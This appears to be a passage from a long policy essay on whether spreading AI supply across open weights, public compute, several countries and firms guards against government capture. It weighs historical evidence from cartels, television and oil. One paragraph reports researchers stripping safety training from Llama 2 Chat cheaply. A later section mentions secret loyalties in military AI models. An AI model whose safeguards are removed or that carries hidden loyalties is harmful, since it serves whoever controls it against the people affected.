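A government that seizes the developer of an open-weight model gets its staff, its chips and any unreleased models. It can't recall weights the developer has already published, because people all over the world have copies. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) points out that a developer can revoke access only for its own customers. He is the technology chief of Mozilla, which supports open models. He counts two million open models on the hosting site Hugging Face, many small enough to run on a laptop.

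The strongest open models need much more hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per weight, that is 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 35 of them just to hold the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) assumed a cloud price of about $5.60 an hour for each H100. At that price, renting 35 for a year would cost about $1.7 million.

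A national newspaper could pay that, or buy the chips and keep them in its own building. A political movement that wanted to serve a model to millions of people would need far more chips and would probably have to rent them from companies the government could pressure. Publishing weights removes the government's hold over the models but not over the compute, 71% of which is owned by five companies.

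The other limit on this safeguard is the quality of the published models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap is 8 points on its index of general capability, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Estimated lags tend to be longer for particular skills, such as reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*) and hacking (UK AI Security Institute results, reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the figures are the institute's.

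| What the test measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|
| General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking tasks, recent models | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking tasks, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |

The institute found a somewhat larger gap on long, multi-step hacking exercises. A model that is half a year old would be good enough for most of what a newspaper or an opposition party does, but their copies would become outdated. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that people who have a model's weights can use it but can't improve on it as a frontier developer could. They would depend on someone outside the government's reach continuing to publish new models.

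The government can download open-weight models too. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used $200 and a single chip to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, after which it complied with the vast majority of harmful requests. Licence terms are also a weak obstacle. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. A tax authority hunting for opposition donors could run an open model on its own computers, and no AI company could refuse or even know about it. Open weights therefore offer the least protection of the four against a government that wants AI for its own use, although they offer the most against denial of access.

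### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 AI companies publicly disagreed over open weights. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two leading American developers as jointly opposed to open models. Two days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter defending open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. OpenAI then signed it, Fortune (2026) reported. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

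The signatories argue that open weights strengthen competition and let customers keep control of their data instead of depending on one provider. They concede that nobody can control weights after release, but they think closed models carry risks too, because outsiders can't see how they fail. They also think relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to expand access to compute for startups and researchers. They don't discuss government seizure, although a few closed providers would be points of failure in that case too.

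Anthropic was the only frontier developer that did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. He considers it irrelevant whether such models have open weights, because the most dangerous might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry.

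Amodei also worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he suggests, an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence took years. He wants three things:

- Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
- Stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs.
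- Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei is right that open weights would not stop a government from obtaining a secret military model, because it needs only one supplier for that. The signatories' point about depending on a few providers is stronger when a government wants to deny AI to its opponents. Amodei doesn't consider in his post what would happen if the American government itself became authoritarian. He believes distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, so his measures, stopping distillation and withholding chips, would probably leave the best open models further behind. Americans would then have a weaker fallback if their own government took over the closed developers.

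Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Many of the startups that signed would save money by building on free models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with free ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had warned that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

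Krikorian reports Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in only 4% of the money. If that is right, closed developers have a lot to lose. But commercial interest doesn't explain everyone's position. Google and OpenAI signed even though they also depend on closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out.

### Publicly owned compute

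Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by governments and philanthropists, that would give scientists frontier-scale compute outside the private laboratories. He accepts that its budget would not match those of the largest AI companies.

Whether public compute helps against capture depends on which public body owns it. If a ministry owns it, the government has its own supply and one fewer owner to persuade when it wants to cut somebody off. Hitler was in that position with radio because the German state held a majority share. Universities, regional governments or a body that answers to the legislature would be more useful owners, because a head of government can't simply give them orders.

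A fairly small public supply of compute could be enough to thwart attempts to cut off access to AI. One percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought by the end of 2025 is 200,000, which could hold more than 5,000 copies of Kimi K3. That could keep a country's newspapers, courts and opposition parties supplied with AI. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each used a million or more H100-equivalents, so the operators of the public supply would probably have to run other people's models instead of training their own at the frontier.

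Funding is the weak point of a large university data centre, which needs money for electricity and new chips every year. If that money comes from a government grant, a minister can threaten to cut it. An endowment or a budget fixed by statute for several years would make this harder.

### Supply from several countries

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter containing the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company couldn't block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter.

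Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the order on Mythos 5. The same day another developer said it was releasing its new models only to a small group of partners at first, because the government had asked it to (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

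Ten companies would offer little more protection than one against a lawful order that binds them all. One government letter to one company cut off every customer in the world from two models, and officials could have sent the same letter to ten companies that afternoon. The government was apparently concerned that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and there is no sign that it wanted to silence anyone.

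All frontier AI developers are currently under the legal authority of one country, the United States. Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. An American government that wanted to deny AI to its opponents couldn't give orders to a company in Paris or Beijing, but it could block the company's website or forbid Americans to use its models. The ban under discussion in July would similarly have forbidden American companies to use Chinese models. Weights that people had already downloaded would be harder to block than an online service.

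For countries other than the United States, relying on a foreign supplier makes it harder for their own government to seize control of that supplier. An Australian prime minister with authoritarian ambitions could not nationalise Anthropic, for example. But Washington can cut off Australia's access, which would hurt Australian courts and newspapers as well as the government. The day after the June order, *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026) called on the Australian government to seek an exemption for allies. A foreign company may also have to hand over its users' conversations to its own government. Running downloaded weights on domestic computers avoids both problems, though the model would still have any censorship or bias that its developer had trained into it.

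A country that builds its own AI industry depends less on foreign suppliers. But it will probably pay more for worse models, at least at first, and its government will have domestic AI companies it can seize. Spreading supply over several countries also does not stop a government from finding a willing seller, since a government that American companies turn down can ask Chinese ones.

### The case for keeping supply concentrated

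Strong models are easier to guard and inspect if they exist in only a few places. If thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing a frontier model's weights from any one site, their chance of succeeding at least once in a year is about 6% with three sites and about 33% with twenty.

A concentrated industry is also easier to regulate. Sastry and colleagues consider compute the best point of control in AI because large data centres are hard to hide, regulators can measure computing power, suppliers can withhold chips from buyers, and few companies make the chips. They note that each type of equipment that countries control to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips have only one.

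The other argument is that small groups could misuse published weights. A government or a few companies can refuse to serve terrorists, but they can't stop anyone from using weights that are already public. A group of officers planning a coup might use an open model to hack military communications without winning over an AI company. Whether this makes a coup more likely depends on how much the same models help the defenders. The state would usually have newer closed models, and a lead of four months or more might let it find and repair weaknesses before the plotters could exploit them. But Amodei's doubts about biological weapons also apply here, since a newer model doesn't help much if the defence takes years to build.

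Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten describes misuse as a serious risk but opposes spending political effort now on banning open models. It predicts that criminals will use these models for damaging attacks and that governments will then quickly ban them. It argues that the first attacks are likely to be small, since the median bioterrorist incident outside state programmes has killed nobody. It acknowledges that AI might improve so fast that a catastrophic attack comes before a small one.

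If that prediction of a ban is right, open weights may be only a temporary safeguard against capture. People could keep their copies but would risk prosecution for using them. A government that wanted to deny AI to its opponents would have a justification the public supports, and perhaps a law already in place.

### Central oversight of compute

Supporters of central oversight want a public body that knows who holds large amounts of AI compute and can stop dangerous uses. Sastry and colleagues, whose corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge, explore ways to do this without endorsing all of them. Cloud companies could report large training runs, and an international registry could record AI chips. More intrusive options include enforcing rules remotely through the chips and having several parties share control over risky training runs.

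They warn that careless controls of this kind could centralise power and threaten privacy. A democratic government might set up a registry and a remote off switch to find and stop secret weapons projects. A later government could replace the head of the agency, ask for a list of everyone who owns more than a few dozen chips, and switch off those belonging to an opposition newspaper. It could do this quickly with an inherited system, whereas building one from nothing would take years and alert its opponents.

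Sastry and colleagues propose leaving small-scale compute out of the system. Their example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered only data centres capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. That is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, each capable of about 10^15, so a newspaper with 35 would be far below the limit. They also recommend judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, public reports and, where possible, putting the rules in a statute. New technology might let a regulator check whether a computation had complied with the rules without learning anything else about it.

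A hostile government could undo some of these protections much faster than others. A minister may be able to lower a threshold by signing a new regulation, and judicial review offers little protection when the judges are loyal to the government. Chips that can't reveal what they are computing, or an off switch that needs approval from several independent bodies, would take longer to defeat. A government would need every one of those bodies to agree, just as Montesinos needed every television owner to cooperate. However, a single body could also block a justified shutdown.

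### A single national project

Some people would go further and merge the leading companies into one national AI project. The project would have fewer sites to guard, its researchers would not have to rush to beat domestic competitors, and legislators would have only one organisation to oversee.

But whoever controlled the project would have the best AI and could deny it to everyone else in the country. Researchers who objected would have no domestic competitor to join. A president who could appoint the project's director would not need to bribe, threaten or seize anyone. The democratic government that created the project would already have done the hardest legal work by getting Congress's approval and compensating shareholders.

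Forethought recommends that governments "coup-proof" any plan for a single centralised project. One way would be to divide control of the chips, the weights and the model's instructions among officials appointed by different institutions. Legislators, judges and other independent bodies could also have access to the project's best models, so that the executive would not be the only branch using them. If several countries owned the project jointly, more governments would have to consent to any change of control, although the country hosting the data centres could still send in soldiers.

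A private industry with five frontier developers offers some protection against capture without any special design, because a president has to deal with five boards. A single project would need safeguards strong enough to make up for losing that protection.

### Safeguards that don't need more firms

Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers. This mainly protects against the leaders of an AI company. If four firms each supply a quarter of an army's drones, a secret loyalty in one firm's models affects only a quarter of the drones. Having several providers gives less protection against a head of state, who commands all the drones and can buy more from the most compliant firm. The Department of Defense had agreements with four AI developers in 2025, which made it easier to punish one of them. So Forethought's other rule, that no single person should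 direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, is at least as important.

Companies can also make themselves harder to capture by dispersing control internally. Forethought wants them to share information about what their models can do, what principles the models follow and how the companies use their compute, and to give several independent groups access to the models' capabilities. A company could require people in different departments to approve any copying of weights or removal of safeguards. Persuading the chief executive would then not be enough for a government to get what it wanted, and more people could warn the public.

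Forethought suggests that governments impose such measures through procurement rules and legislation. A government that plans to abuse AI will not do this, so the measures have to be in place beforehand and be hard to repeal. Legislators would also need their own technical staff to notice if the executive stopped enforcing them.

The law could also limit how a government takes control of AI companies, but the June order shows how weak limits can be when they apply only after the government has acted. The Commerce Department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule about exports to foreign military intelligence, a use of these powers that the law firm Mayer Brown calls novel. The department's published opinions had said that remote access to software was not an export, and a bill in Congress would have given it authority over such access. A customer with employees in Canada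 sued, but Anthropic had already switched off the models. The order lasted only 18 days, while the Supreme Court took 55 days to rule on Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

A stronger law would require a judge's approval before the government could shut down a model or take over a company. It would also end any emergency order after a few days unless Congress renewed it. It could treat buying controlling shares the same way as seizing a whole company. Such a law could still let the government take dangerous models off the market. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

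These measures would not stop a government that ignores its courts. They would help most soon after a leader takes office, when judges are still independent and company lawyers can still tell their clients to wait for a ruling.

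## What the historical cases can and cannot show

The histories of German cartels, Peruvian television and Venezuelan oil each follow one government dealing with one industry. A single history doesn't show whether the same capture would have been harder if the industry had had more owners, which is the comparison behind the claim about AI supply. The best-known histories can also mislead in other ways.

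### Why the obvious cases mislead

The historical cases are mostly ones in which capture succeeded, because abandoned attempts leave less evidence. Historians write about Nazi Germany because it became a dictatorship. McMillan and Zoido could add up Montesinos's bribes because he had filmed himself paying them and then lost power. A leader who considered bribing forty television channels and gave up would have left no such recordings.

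Choosing cases by their outcome can make an irrelevant factor look like a cause. In a hypothetical set of 100 countries whose leaders want to capture an important industry, a few owners hold the industry in 60 countries and many owners hold it in 40. If the number of owners makes no difference and one leader in five succeeds in each group, there will be 12 captures of concentrated industries and 8 of dispersed ones. Someone who studied only those 20 captures would find that 60% involved concentrated industries and might conclude that concentration had helped, even though concentrated industries also made up 60% of the failures (48 of 80).

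In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) makes a similar complaint about research on the Middle East. Nearly every government there had been authoritarian since independence, so studying the region alone could hardly show what difference oil had made.

Another difficulty is that governments concentrate industries after taking power, as Hitler's did with its compulsory cartels, so a measure of German concentration in 1938 would include a result of the dictatorship along with any cause of it. Counting owners before the leader takes office avoids most of this problem, and the counts of German cartels from before 1933 are early enough. Even an early count can mislead if a previous government had concentrated the industry to make it easier to supervise, as happened with German radio.

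A third factor may also have caused both the concentration and the capture. The Depression put about six million Germans out of work by early 1932, which helped the Nazis at the polls, and falling prices gave firms a reason to join cartels. Cartels and the Nazi vote could therefore have grown together even if no cartel helped Hitler. In Peru, weak courts could have caused both, since judges who take instructions can protect a well-connected owner from competitors and help a president take a channel away from its owner. Rearmament also makes the cases harder to interpret. A rearming government needs steel and chemicals, and these industries tend to have few firms because the plants are so large.

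Even without these problems, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. For Germany, researchers would need to see Hitler in January 1933 with the same president, army and unemployment but no cartels. They have to use other comparisons instead, but German radio and newspapers differed in more than their number of owners, and comparing Germany with another country changes almost everything. Adena and colleagues could compare districts with good and poor radio reception, but a comparison between districts can't test the effect of the number of owners, which is the same throughout a country.

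### The four combinations

A partial remedy for choosing cases by their outcome is to look for all four combinations of industry structure and result.

| | Government gained control | Government failed to gain or keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Few owners | German chemicals after 1933; South Korean conglomerates before 1987 | American steel in 1952; South Korean conglomerates after 1987 |
| Many owners | Soviet farms, 1929 to 1937 | Polish farms after 1956 |

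South Korea appears twice because its government changed while its industry stayed concentrated. After Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in 1961, his government nationalised the commercial banks and used their loans to build up a few family-owned conglomerates (chaebol). By 1984 the ten largest had sales equal to about two thirds of the country's GNP, though this overstates their weight because sales figures count some goods more than once. They still could not safely defy the government. In 1985, under President Chun Doo-hwan, the banks cut off credit to Kukje, one of the largest groups, and the government divided its companies among competitors. By most accounts, this was because Kukje's chairman had given too little to foundations linked to Chun.

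Chun's power over the conglomerates did not prevent direct presidential elections. His chosen successor accepted them in June 1987, after weeks of mass protests, and South Korea held one that December. The approaching 1988 Seoul Olympics and American calls for restraint also gave Chun reasons to avoid a bloody crackdown. The case counts mainly against the third step of the claim, that control of an important supply helps a government escape limits on its power. It offers little evidence on whether Chun would have found five hundred companies harder to control than ten.

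The Soviet Union shows that a government can collectivize an industry with millions of owners. In 1928 about 25 million peasant households farmed the country's land, and the government wanted their grain for the cities and for export. In late 1929 officials began forcing them into collective farms on a large scale. By March 1930 they had signed up more than half of all households, at least on paper. Peasants slaughtered their animals instead of handing them over, and the police recorded more than 13,000 riots and other disturbances that year. Stalin retreated for a time, and when officials let households leave, the share in collective farms fell below a quarter within months. The government then resumed the campaign, and by 1937 about 93% of households were in collective farms.

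Controlling so many farms took the government eight years and enormous force. It deported about 1.8 million peasants in 1930 and 1931, the country lost around half its horses by 1933, and more than five million people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933. Having many owners made control harder but didn't prevent it. The added burden deterred Stalin much less than it would deter the leader in the press model, because Stalin made the peasants bear most of it.

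The Soviet government also seems to have believed that fewer owners would be easier to control. It combined the farms of 25 million households into roughly 240,000 collective farms, and a main purpose was to collect grain from them. This case supports the claim that concentration makes control easier, and it is the clearest example of a regime creating concentration after it took power.

Poland's Communist government tried something similar from 1948, with much less violence. During a political crisis in 1956 it let farmers leave the collective farms, most of which dissolved within months. Private farmers still held about three quarters of the farmland when Communist rule ended in 1989. Poland's dispersed farms escaped capture and the Soviet Union's did not, probably more because of how much force each government was willing to use than because of the number of farms. The Polish government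 also stayed in power for another 33 years after the crisis without controlling the farms.

These examples show that concentration is neither necessary nor sufficient for capture. They don't show how much more likely it makes capture, because that requires comparing how often capture happens with and without concentration across many cases.

### Oil and dictatorship

Research on oil comes closest to such a count. A few companies usually run a country's oil industry, and governments have often seized it. If a seizable industry helps rulers avoid elections, countries with a lot of oil should be less democratic than similar countries without it.

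Ross tested whether oil and mineral exports make countries less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its oil exports as a share of GDP. Higher oil exports predicted a lower score five years later, after allowing for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, and the country's earlier score. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points, and exports of other minerals had a similar effect.

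Ross also tested farm exports, which brings his study closer to comparing concentrated and dispersed industries. Food exports were associated with slightly more democracy, and other farm exports had no clear association with it. Mines and oilfields generally have far fewer owners than farms, so the contrast with oil and minerals fits the claim about concentration. But Ross gives other reasons for it. Oil and minerals earn rents, meaning they sell for well above what they cost to produce, and most of this money goes to the state. Farming produces little rent, its revenue goes mostly to private individuals, and it employs many more workers. His data can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the number of owners.

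He reports in a footnote that his main result, the effect of oil, was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country mainly with itself at other times. Oil countries may have been less democratic for some lasting reason that his other variables missed.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) based their challenge on comparisons of this kind. Using data going back to 1800, they examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. More resource wealth seemed to go with less democracy in only 8 of them and with more democracy in 19. They found no clear pattern in the other 26. They also found no evidence of a resource curse in statistical tests on as many as 163 countries.

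Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion. They object that Haber and Menaldo did not properly compare resource-rich countries with the rest. Many oil countries became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved further and faster, so oil may still have left the oil countries less democratic than they would otherwise have been.

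They also think the effect of oil changed around 1980. They counted a country as an oil producer if it produced at least $100 of oil and gas per person in a year.

| Period | Yearly chance of becoming democratic, other countries | Yearly chance, oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 to 1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981 to 2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

If the later rates held for all 22 years, a country without much oil would have a 56% chance of becoming democratic during that time, compared with 29% for an oil producer. The break also appeared in statistical models with fixed effects, although adding fixed effects had made Ross's original result disappear. The effect was modest, though. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

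### What changed in the 1970s

Their explanation is that governments captured the industry. Until the late 1960s, seven Western companies took most of the rents from oil production outside the West. Then producing countries nationalised their oil or forced the companies to accept new contracts, mostly between 1973 and 1976. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They argue that this money let dictators withstand the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, but say they can't prove it without better data on nationalisation.

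If this is right, it is good evidence that control of an industry helps rulers escape elections. It is weaker evidence on whether concentrated ownership makes that control easier to get. Seven companies dominated the world's oil for decades, and in that period oil producers became democratic about as often as other countries. So concentrated private ownership, mostly foreign, did no visible harm to democracy before governments took over the industry. But few countries produced much oil before 1960, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

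The way the oil companies lost control suggests that their size sometimes mattered more than how many there were. Libya had brought in many smaller companies to compete with the largest ones. In 1970 its new military government put pressure on one of the smaller companies, Occidental, which got nearly all its non-US oil from Libya. Occidental asked Exxon for replacement oil at cost. When Exxon refused, Occidental accepted a higher price and higher taxes, and the other companies soon followed. A very large company with oilfields in several countries could have held out longer, as Galbraith's idea of countervailing power suggests.

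*Petro-friends* (Lee 2021) raises a problem for Andersen and Ross's explanation. Among 120 developing countries from 1962 to 2006, leaders were less likely to lose office when foreign companies owned the oil industry. Lee thinks this is because foreign governments protect leaders who look after their companies. In Gabon in 1990, for example, French troops intervened during riots against President Omar Bongo, whose country was an important source of oil for a French company. A leader may therefore benefit from oil without seizing it. This doesn't quite contradict Andersen and Ross, who studied whether countries became democratic, while Lee studied whether individual leaders stayed in office.

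Lee also argues that leaders nationalise oil only when they feel secure enough to survive the foreign reaction. If so, leaders who nationalise would tend to rule longer even if nationalisation did nothing to keep them in power. *Resource Discovery and the Political Fortunes of National Leaders* (Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2020) partly avoids this reverse causation by studying news of major oil discoveries, whose timing depends heavily on luck. According to the University of Sussex's summary, such discoveries keep autocrats in power. But a discovery adds to a country's oil without necessarily changing how many companies own it.

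### Who owns the oil

Most researchers measured how much oil a country had and ignored who owned it. In *Oil is Not a Curse*, Jones Luong and Weinthal (2010) argue that the harm in oil-rich countries comes from who owns the oil. They compared five oil-rich former Soviet republics. The state owned and controlled the industry in Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. In Azerbaijan the state owned it, but foreign investors had a large role. Foreign companies owned it in Kazakhstan, and private Russian companies owned it in Russia. They conclude that these arrangements explain why the five countries developed different systems of taxing and spending, and they treat Russia as the one that avoided the usual patterns of an oil state.

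The shared Soviet past makes this a better comparison than most. But the book's outcome is how governments tax and spend, and none of the five countries was a democracy when the book came out. Russia's private owners also did not stay independent. The government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main shareholder of the oil company Yukos, in October 2003, and by the end of 2004 the state company Rosneft owned Yukos's largest production business. Russia had several other big private oil companies at the time, but their presence did not protect Yukos.

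Later work has made the link between oil and dictatorship look less certain. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner find that the link comes overwhelmingly from the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and they attribute the apparent effect to survivorship bias. Some of the small Gulf states might not exist as separate countries without oil, so there are no similar states without oil to compare them with. After correcting for this, they find no evidence of a curse. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships were more likely to become democratic if they had oil, so the pattern may even be reversed there.

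Oil is at best a rough substitute for AI supply. The studies described here look at the amount of oil, or at whether the state or a private company owns it, and none counts the number of owners before an attempted seizure. Rulers also want oil mainly for its revenue, which lets them tax people less and reward supporters, whereas a government that seized an AI company in 2026 would mostly want what the models can do. Other industries may also differ from oil. A review in War on the Rocks criticises Paasha Mahdavi's book on nationalisation for relying too heavily on oil as its example of a natural resource.

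### What a single case can establish

A well-documented case can show that a particular mechanism operated. Army memoranda record that ITT gave in on the day it heard it might be the only telegraph company refusing, so we can be fairly confident that a competitor's compliance helped change ITT's answer, regardless of how the case came to historians' attention. The case doesn't show how often the tactic works.

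A single case can also refute a universal claim. American steel shows that a government cannot always take over an industry with few owners, and Soviet farming shows that having many owners does not always prevent a takeover. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* describes a recent example from Guyana, where a huge oil discovery has not transformed politics as the resource curse theory would suggest. That counts against the claim that oil always has this effect, but not against Andersen and Ross's weaker claim that it changes the odds.

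Historical cases can also show how much was paid and when events happened. Montesinos's receipts show what he paid for the silence of Peru's television channels under their existing ownership, but estimating what he would have paid if there had been twice as many channels requires a model. In Germany, the industrialists made their large joint donation after Hitler's appointment, so it can't explain the appointment.

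### How far the German record should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should matter:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

A reader might start with even odds that concentration makes capture considerably easier for a government that needs a whole industry. The evidence is the German record, in which large firms paid the new government within weeks and the cartels became part of its administration.

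We would expect a record like this if the claim were true, but the record could look similar if the claim were false. Germany had cartels whether or not they helped Hitler, and a government preparing for war will use whatever organisations it finds. Suppose the chance of seeing such a record is 45% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. These figures are guesses, chosen because the evidence fits both possibilities fairly well. The ratio is 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5, so even odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

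The table also shows the effect of stronger evidence, three times as likely if the claim is true.

| Probability beforehand | After the German record (ratio 1.5) | After stronger evidence (ratio 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 75% | 82% | 90% |

The German record therefore raises a sceptic's estimate only from 25% to 33%. Even this may be too much, because the calculation assumes Germany was picked at random. Suppose a writer searched 20 dictatorships for one that fitted the claim. If the claim were false and each case still had a 30% chance of fitting it, the writer would find at least one 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.7²⁰). If the claim were true, the figure would be almost exactly 100%. The ratio of the two probabilities would be about 1.001, so readers who learned only that the writer had found an example should hardly change their minds.

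The right ratio for Germany is probably between 1 and 1.5. Most people study Nazi Germany because of its crimes and the war, which have nothing to do with cartels. But opponents of monopoly had good reason to talk about IG Farben rather than Soviet farms.

More cases would help if they were independent. Two independent cases, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have a combined ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, enough to raise a 50% probability to 69%. German cartels and German radio can't count as two full cases, since the same government controlled both during the same crisis. The Soviet case might raise the odds a little, even though the government succeeded, because controlling millions of farms should be very difficult if the claim is true.

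### Carrying a finding over to AI

A convincing result about oil or broadcasting would apply to AI only if several things were similar:

- The government needs the same number of suppliers. Montesinos had to silence every large channel, but a tax authority that wants a model to read files needs only one company.
- The owners make their own decisions. Ten AI developers who rent from the same three cloud companies may give a government only three decisions to influence.
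- Control lasts about as long. An oilfield stays where it is, but a seized AI company can fall behind within a year if it loses its researchers and its supply of chips.
- The industry depends on its staff to a similar extent. Chávez had to replace thousands of oil workers, and someone who seized a highly automated AI company might not need to.
- Courts are about as strong. Most of Peru's judges held provisional posts, whereas American judges blocked much of the government's action against Anthropic.

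A historical case applies to AI only if the two share whatever produced the original result. Oil and compute both need expensive equipment, for example, but this wouldn't matter if oil helped dictators mainly by replacing taxes.

### Evidence that would change the estimate

For Germany, the most useful evidence would show whether the government took control of industries with cartels faster than those without, a comparison missing from Crane's account. Among industries that mattered equally for rearmament, researchers could record how much of each industry's output cartels covered in 1932 and how long the government then took to control its prices and production. If industries without cartels took a year or two longer to control, a ratio of 3 would be reasonable. Ferguson and Voth's work on listed firms suggests that such a study is feasible.

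Jones Luong and Weinthal's chapter *Taking Domestic Politics Seriously* draws on a database of ownership in oil-rich developing countries from the late 1800s to 2005. If researchers added the number and size of the oil companies in each country before nationalisation, they could check whether governments that faced one large company nationalised sooner than those that faced ten small ones.

A broader study would start with attempts at capture instead of successes. It could take every elected leader who tried to remove a term limit and record who owned the country's main television, telephone and internet companies beforehand. Leaders who failed, or never approached the owners, would count as much as those who succeeded.

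AI companies will also provide evidence. The most informative event, more so than Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, would be a government asking several cloud companies to drop a lawful customer when no statute required them to. If one company refused and the customer could move there, that would be direct evidence that an additional owner can protect people. If every company complied, that would suggest their decisions are too closely linked for the number of companies to matter much. The public might not hear about such a request for years, as happened with the telegraph companies, so a lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that governments aren't making them.
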